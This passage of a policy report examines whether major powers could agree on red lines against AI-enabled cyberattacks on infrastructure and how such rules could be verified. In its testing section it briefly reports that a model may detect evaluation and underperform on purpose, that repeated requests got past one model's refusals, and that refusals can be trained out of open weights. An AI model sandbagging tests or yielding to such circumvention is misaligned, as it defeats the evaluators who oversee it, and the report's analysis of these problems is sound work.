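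The administration objects more broadly to international control of AI. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the US delegation rejected global governance of the technology. A worldwide limit on what models can do, or on who may release them, would be hard to reconcile with that position. A bilateral arrangement with China might be easier, because it would not give an international body authority over American companies.

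### China

China's stated position on infrastructure is stronger than the UN norm. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), its foreign ministry proposes that no country "shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". The sentence has no exception for operations that a state considers lawful. The paper emphasizes systems that affect people's wellbeing and the public interest, including energy, transport, water and finance.

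The same list includes "defense science, technology and industry". A rule that protected weapons manufacturers in wartime would go well beyond the law of armed conflict, under which an arms factory can be a legitimate target. Other military powers would probably refuse it, so negotiators would have to remove that item or limit the rule to peacetime.

Like the UN norm, the proposal does not mention pre-positioning, or gaining access for later use. In July, China's delegate described a somewhat wider rule that also covered stealing important data from infrastructure, but still did not mention pre-positioning. The position paper calls for new international rules but does not say they should be binding, and in the July debate China presented its ideas as additions to the existing norms.

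The omission matters because of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the United States and its allies warned that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They said it had kept access to some of them for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or conflict.

China denies this. The official who gave the 2024 speech cited reports from a Chinese government cybersecurity centre that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware gang. The official said US intelligence agencies and security companies had spread the story of Chinese involvement to win budgets and contracts, and also accused the United States of pre-positioning in infrastructure around the world, including China's.

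The ransomware explanation is hard to believe, because extortionists have little reason to stay hidden inside a utility for years without demanding money. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission. China's accusation against the United States is also plausible, given the earlier report about Russia's grid. If both accusations are correct, each government has something to give up and reason to doubt the other's promises.

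China is more open than the United States to international rules on AI models. It wants global standards for testing large models and rating their risks. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*, delivered in Geneva in May, Wang (2026) criticised the United States for allowing a company to test a powerful new model with only a small group of firms and institutions. He did not name the model, but almost certainly meant Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He objected to company rules replacing national ones, and warned that the arrangement put every country's networks at risk.

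This is a fair objection to a release limit that one country's companies control. If only American firms and their chosen partners can use a model to find flaws, everyone else has to trust them to report what they find. But China also insists that each country may choose its own path for developing AI. It would probably welcome a say over American models but be much less willing to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese ones.

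### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI directly, although they have published few details. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could let one side ask whether a suspicious operation was deliberate before responding, but it does not oblige either side to refrain from anything.

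Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed more specifically that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

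The spoken and written versions differ, so it is difficult to know what either side has accepted. An agreement on human involvement in military decisions could cover an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, but an intelligence agency might argue that its operations are not military. Wang said in May that China was open to talks with the United States on cybersecurity.

### Russia

Russia has asked for a binding treaty for longer than any other major power. It published a concept for a UN convention on international information security in 2011 and, with a few partners including Belarus and North Korea, submitted an updated version in 2023. The convention would emphasise sovereignty and non-interference, and would address attacks on critical infrastructure among other threats. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism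 has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association.

Western governments distrust the proposal partly because of the word "information". Cybersecurity usually means protecting computers and networks, while Russia's term also covers what people read and say on them. Under the 2011 concept, information that erodes a society's traditional moral and cultural values counted as a threat. A treaty on those terms could help governments justify censorship. Russia did little to ease this concern in July, when its delegate complained that satellite internet services had been used to incite protests and argued that their operators must strictly follow the law of each country they serve.

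The other reason is Russia's conduct. In July France accused Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, of attacking it for more than ten years. Germany said some Russian operations in several EU countries and Ukraine could have caused catastrophic damage to energy infrastructure, such as electricity networks and dams. Poland accused Russia of establishing lasting access to critical systems, with water treatment plants and the energy sector among its targets. Russia called the accusations fabrications and said NATO countries were building up offensive forces and practising attacks on Russian infrastructure.

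A government can sincerely want a treaty and still break it. A state that feels weaker than NATO, for example, has an obvious interest in limiting NATO's operations. Western states could in principle negotiate a narrow ban on infrastructure attacks without the provisions on content. But Russia has shown little sign that it would accept such a deal, and after the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, other states would want more than a promise from Russia.

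Russia's enthusiasm for binding rules does not clearly extend to AI. In July it criticised foreign technology companies, including AI developers, for working with their countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies, but this did not amount to a proposal to limit models. Russia has resisted binding rules in the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). This suggests that it would also be wary of a binding requirement for human control over cyber operations.

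### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom openly conducts offensive cyber operations and argues that a state can do so responsibly. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the National Cyber Force, which runs many of these operations, promised to keep them accountable, precise and calibrated, meaning that it would assess and control their effects. These principles restrict how Britain operates but do not permanently rule out any category of target.

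British legal policy similarly leaves room for some intrusions. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said that coercive operations disrupting energy supplies or essential medical care could violate the ban on intervention. But the UK does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, so it may consider an intrusion that stops short of coercion, such as quiet pre-positioning, lawful.

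In July, Britain joined its European allies at the UN in condemning Russian cyber activity. Britain and France also lead the Pall Mall Process, an effort to curb irresponsible trade in commercial hacking tools. Participating states adopted a voluntary code of practice in April 2025, and France announced at the July session that talks were starting on guidelines for the industry. The process shows that Britain will support limits on who can obtain dangerous tools, at least when those limits are voluntary and don't restrict its own forces.

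The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has responded to AI mainly with advice on defence. In 2026 it and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced models threatened critical infrastructure worldwide. At the July session Canada urged organisations to improve ordinary security and to defend themselves with the most capable models, and a capability limit would conflict with that advice.

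### European Union

The EU prefers to apply existing law. The *EU Statement* (2026), from the bloc's diplomatic service (EEAS), points out that binding international law already prohibits using cyber tools to interfere coercively in another state's affairs. The EU wants the Global Mechanism to help governments put the norms into practice. More than 100 states have now published their views on how international law applies, individually or through regional groups, and the EU takes this as evidence that the law is adequate.

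States can publish their views and still disagree, as EU members France and Germany do about sovereignty. France said in 2019 that another state violates French sovereignty if it penetrates French systems. Germany argued in 2021 that minor effects below a certain threshold do not count as a violation. Pre-positioning in a grid would therefore be unlawful in France's view, but it might not be in Germany's until it caused significant effects.

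The EU has no offensive cyber force, but several members do, and France has published a doctrine for offensive operations. The EU responds to attacks mainly through diplomacy, including sanctions. On 13 July 2026 it sanctioned people and groups in what France called the Russian cyber threat ecosystem. Sanctions need the agreement of all member governments, so one reluctant government can block or weaken them.

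The EU has gone further on AI than the other four powers in one respect, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice lists cyber offence as one of these risks. This is close to a release limit for the European market. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict an army's own hacking tools.

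Members emphasise different dangers. In July France warned of a divide between countries with access to the most capable models and those without. This resembles Wang's complaint but does not criticise Washington. Germany stressed that defenders are under pressure to fix flaws faster, and announced a new institute for AI safety and security.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

France tried to build wider support for AI safeguards through the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious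 incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Those promises could help companies notice a model that is becoming dangerous to infrastructure, but they do not ban anyone from attacking a power grid. The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, an older French initiative from 2018, addressed such attacks more directly. Its supporters agreed to work together to prevent malicious cyber activity that causes significant harm to critical infrastructure. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia never did, and the call is not binding either.

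### Which rules each government could accept

None of the five has published a position on all four kinds of rule, so the table is an inference from their statements and policies.

| Government | Capability limit | Release limit | Use ban | Human-authorisation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very unlikely | Unlikely as a global rule | Only as a voluntary norm | Possible in a deal with China |
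| China | Unlikely if it restricts Chinese developers | Possible under shared international standards | Likely for sabotage, unclear for pre-positioning | Likely in general terms |
| Russia | Unclear | Unclear | Likely in a treaty on its own terms | Doubtful if binding |
| United Kingdom | Unlikely | Possible, especially if voluntary | Only as a voluntary norm | Possible, since it fits British doctrine |
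| European Union | Unlikely | Likely for civilian developers | Likely if based on existing law | Possible, but members control their own forces |

A ban on use has the most support in principle, because all five governments already say that states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure. They disagree about whether the rule should be binding, when an attack might be lawful, and whether the rule covers gaining access for later use. Specifying that the rule applies to AI-enabled attacks would not settle these disagreements.

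The human-authorisation rule looks more promising between the United States and China, whose leaders have both endorsed some form of human control. Their armed forces would also give up the least under this rule, since each could keep its access to the other's infrastructure.

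## How compliance could be checked and violations answered

To check a capability limit, an inspector would have to find out what a model can do. For a release limit, the inspector would look at who can get the model and which safeguards come with it. Checking a use ban would mean establishing who carried out an attack, and checking a human-authorisation rule would require an outsider to know what happened inside a military headquarters before the attack began. Governments seem most willing to accept the use ban and the human-authorisation rule, which are also the hardest to check.

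### Testing models before release

Testers can check a capability limit by giving a model hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off and comparing the results with an agreed threshold. Under a release limit, a developer could still release a model that exceeded the threshold, but only with controls that the testers had tried and failed to break.

National institutes already do some of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test leading American developers' models before release, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. CAISI has also assessed a foreign model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 too and also placed it behind the leaders. Neither institute needed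 Z.ai's permission, because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra runs only on computers its developer controls, so a full test requires the developer's cooperation.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes that governments license advanced models, require safety audits and punish violations at home. An independent body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would develop common auditing methods and check models from any company or country. The campaign suggests that the international network of national AI institutes could help. China was not a founding member of that network in 2024, so Chinese developers would need some other reason to trust the results.

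The comparison with the IAEA has limits. Its inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, and can notice if some goes missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The IAEA also does not inspect the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency with the same limits would inspect companies but not the American or Chinese armed forces, which are among the most likely to attack a foreign power grid.

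Military models are probably the largest gap in checking compliance. US Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command intends to test and deploy the strongest models it can get, even foreign ones. If a military adapts a commercial model on a classified network, it creates a system that no civilian tester has seen. Inspectors could watch the huge data centres where companies train new models, but adapting an existing model takes far less computing power and is much easier to hide.

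Tests can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails may only have needed better tools or more attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that its results probably slightly understate the models' full ability, because the testers did not tune their set-up to each one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

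Models also change after testing. Developers update them, users connect them to new tools, and anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals. A passed test would therefore apply only to one version in one set-up, so a capability limit would need repeated tests for as long as anyone used the model. Violations of a release limit are easier to detect, because a developer cannot publish a model's weights in secret, but by the time inspectors see the violation, other people have copies.

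### How much time a limit on closed models would buy

If states restricted only closed models, the limit could fail within months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated, based on GLM-5.3, that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Suppose a developer finished a dangerous closed model on 1 January 2027 and kept it under strict control. If the gap stayed the same, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability by July or early August. The UN's Global Mechanism holds one substantive plenary a year, so the restriction could lose most of its value between two meetings.

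AISI found a similar gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt to break into one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. Safeguards did little to impede the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers repeated the request until it complied. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a separate evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

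The gap between open and closed models could widen again. AISI warned that its results do not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Some open-weight developers may also learn from the outputs of closed models, in which case tighter control of closed models would slow those developers down.

Six months is also useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, but a published fix can help attackers too. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An organisation that installs updates slowly, as many hospitals do, could therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

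A release limit would have to cover open-weight models to achieve much, and that would mean restricting Chinese developers in particular. One of them, Z.ai, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, although it publishes GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI ranks highest for hacking. These positions may be consistent, because the campaign's example concerns agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Z.ai could argue that GLM-5.3 falls short of that, but nobody can settle the question without an agreed test.

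### Finding out who attacked

A ban on use depends on attribution, which means establishing with enough confidence to act who carried out or ordered an operation. Investigators usually begin with technical traces, such as the malicious code, the servers that controlled it and the hours when the attackers were active. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or information from inside the attackers' networks. Ministers then decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse another government, and whether doing so is worth the damage to diplomatic relations.

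Attributing a cyberattack to a state can take months. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted 80 of 236 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and led to more than 6,900 cancelled appointments, according to Rafiq (2026), in *2025 Cyber Stability Conference*. The United States formally blamed North Korea that December. The best evidence in such cases is often secret, so other countries have to decide whether to trust the accuser.

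Rafiq also describes an exercise about a fictional attack on water and power systems. A security company links the malware to a group connected to another state, and the victim and its partners trace the operation to that state's territory. In a real dispute, this evidence would not prove that the state had violated a ban on use, because a criminal gang may have acted alone. The accusers would have to show that the government directed or controlled the group, and governments use proxies partly to prevent such proof.

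Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, note that attribution has become faster and more precise. Autonomous agents could reverse some of that progress. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as the code it reuses and the hours it works. An agent can write new code for every target and work at any hour, and two rival governments could use the same downloaded model.

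Agents also make it harder to establish intent. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that harmful behaviour may arise from a mix of algorithms, training data and network conditions that investigators cannot easily reconstruct. This would make it hard to disprove a government's claim that the damage was an accident.

Proving that attackers used AI may be harder still. A victim can see the commands that reached its computers but usually not whether a person or a model wrote them. Speed is a clue, but the ordinary automated programs that hackers have used for decades are also fast. The main exception is an attack through an AI company's service, such as the Chinese campaign that used Claude, because the company may have records of the hackers' requests. Hackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave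 the developer no such records.

A ban limited to AI-enabled attacks would give an accused state a second defence besides denying the attack. It could admit to attacking a power grid but insist that its officers had done so without AI. Investigators would not need to determine whether AI was used if the rule covered every cyberattack on the listed targets.

### Checking that a human decided

The obvious evidence of compliance with a human-authorisation rule is a log of who approved an operation, when, and what they knew about it. Few militaries would show such a log to a rival, because a useful one would identify the target and the route into its network, and might reveal how quickly commanders make decisions. The rival could use this to remove the intruder and plan its own attacks.

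The rival would also have to believe the log, since an officer could write an approval after the event. To partly address this, a military could publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record when it was made, and disclose the record itself only in a dispute. The rival could then check that nobody had altered the record since, but not that the officer had thought about the decision or that every operation had a record.

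States would also have to agree on what counts as human control. They would need to settle how many approvals are required, what the approving officer must know about likely harm to civilians, how long an approval lasts, and whether someone must be able to stop the agent while it works. Jiang, who proposed a shared US-Chinese definition, writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining human control in practice needs more research on how militaries use AI.

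American and Chinese experts have made a modest start by writing a pair of glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. The glossaries were meant to help each side understand what the other means by its terms, which is easier than agreeing on one meaning.

Governments may not want a precisely worded agreement. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, found that Chinese discussions of military AI emphasise human control led by the Communist Party and are deliberately ambiguous, to balance international cooperation with national security. Vague wording makes an agreement easier to sign but gives inspectors little to check. A human-authorisation rule could still help without inspections, because commanders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war. That motive is weaker for a state that thinks it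 will lose unless its systems respond within seconds.

### Responses to a violation

Governments that identify an attacker can blame it publicly, impose sanctions or prosecute the people involved. They can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that international law permits against a state that has broken its obligations, to make it stop. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and a victim that takes them against the wrong state breaks the law itself. Breaking a voluntary norm alone does not justify countermeasures, so victims could use them in response to violations of a binding red line but not of a purely political one.

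According to Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), states often face no consequences for cyber operations, even unlawful ones, although their victims have ways to respond. When governments do respond, the effect is difficult to measure. Hurel and Mott conclude that it remains unclear whether Western efforts at deterrence have made attacks on infrastructure less frequent or less severe.

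The best-documented response concerned espionage. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China suspended its participation in a joint working group on cybersecurity (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026), and none of the officers has stood trial. However, the security company FireEye later reported that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had begun to fall in mid-2014, and in 2015 China promised not to steal commercial secrets. The charges may have contributed, but China was also reorganising its armed forces, and American officials later accused it of breaking the promise. The case suggests that prosecution can have some effect even without an arrest. It is weaker evidence about attacks on power grids, which a state might consider important enough to accept much more severe consequences.

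Suppose a state violates a red line when its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. An attack on a rival's grid is worth 10 to the state, and the penalty would be a loss of 40. The victim has a 50% chance of identifying the state and, if it does, a 40% chance of responding. The chance of punishment is therefore 20%, which makes the expected penalty 8. This is less than the gain of 10, so the state attacks.

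If better attribution raised the chance of identification to 70%, the expected penalty would be 11.2 and the state would hold back. It would also hold back if the chance of a response rose to 60% with identification still at 50%, because the expected penalty would be 12. A red line could plausibly raise the chance of a response if it made allies more willing to join in sanctions. But if autonomous agents cut the chance of identification to 25%, with the original chance of a response, the expected penalty would fall to 4, and the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter the attack.

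False accusations weaken deterrence too. If a state that obeyed the rule still had a 5% chance of wrongful punishment, it would face an expected penalty of 2. Attacking would then raise its expected penalty by only 6, not 8. These numbers are invented, and no government can measure its gains this precisely. In a war, the gain from attacking might outweigh any realistic penalty. The threat of punishment also doesn't directly prevent accidents, although it may persuade governments to supervise their agents more closely.

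### A hotline for AI incidents

To handle accidents, Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline between the United States and China. If an AI system behaved unexpectedly, its government could call to say that nobody had ordered the operation or that officials were still investigating the cause, AsiaOne reports. The other side might then wait before retaliating.

The record of the existing military line between the United States and China is discouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon, China refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Its defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. According to Fortune (2023), David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the United States, said Chinese officials answered test calls and holiday greetings but were very reluctant to use the line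 for anything substantive.

Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing sees such hotlines as encouraging risky American behaviour, much as seatbelts might encourage speeding. Chinese officials also avoid talking until top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An automated exchange between two networks could be over by then. Even when officials are willing to talk, the current hotline requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, as Karson and Koh point out.

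China did use the line in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart that President Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Beijing welcomed the call because it thought American military action might be imminent. An unexplained attack on China's power grid could raise the same fear, so Beijing might well answer a call from Washington if an American system had caused the damage. The balloon crisis is a better guide to what would happen if a Chinese system had caused the damage and Washington wanted an explanation.

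The channel's design could make an answer more likely. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would put it in civilian agencies, use it regularly and restrict it to technical facts, excluding any discussion of blame. Freeman and McFarland favour considering a text system in which a junior official can confirm receipt without replying. But a civilian agency might not know what its own military's agent was doing, which is an argument for Jiang's version.

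A hotline cannot verify compliance, since a state that attacked deliberately could use it to claim an accident. Lonergan (2026) similarly argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel the United States and China announced in September is a confidence-building measure and not arms control, because it has no means of verification or enforcement.

### Comparisons with chemical and biological weapons

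Sceptics often say a ban nobody can verify is worthless, while supporters reply that it still sets a standard. Two treaties provide a test. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an international organisation whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes.

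Sceptics' best example is the biological treaty, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. But inspectors do not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, yet international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

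Chemical weapons inspectors made it harder for Syria to dismiss the accusation against it as enemy propaganda. A similar team for cyberattacks could examine a hospital's computers after an attack, at the victim's invitation. This would be much less intrusive than testing every military's AI models. The investigators would still lack the secret intelligence often needed to establish who was responsible, and they would have no stockpile to count or destroy.

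Supporters are right that the biological weapons treaty has had some value without inspectors. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and when Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme, he promised to end it. But some of the restraint credited to the treaty may have had other causes. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States had renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed. Cyber operations are more useful to armed forces, which use them regularly, so states would be more tempted to break an unverified ban on them.

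A ban on attacking infrastructure would in one way be easier to monitor than the biological treaty, because people notice when the electricity goes off, whereas the Soviet Union hid laboratories for nearly two decades. Investigators might still be unable to prove who caused an outage or whether AI was involved. Pre-positioning causes no outage to alert them and can stay hidden for years.
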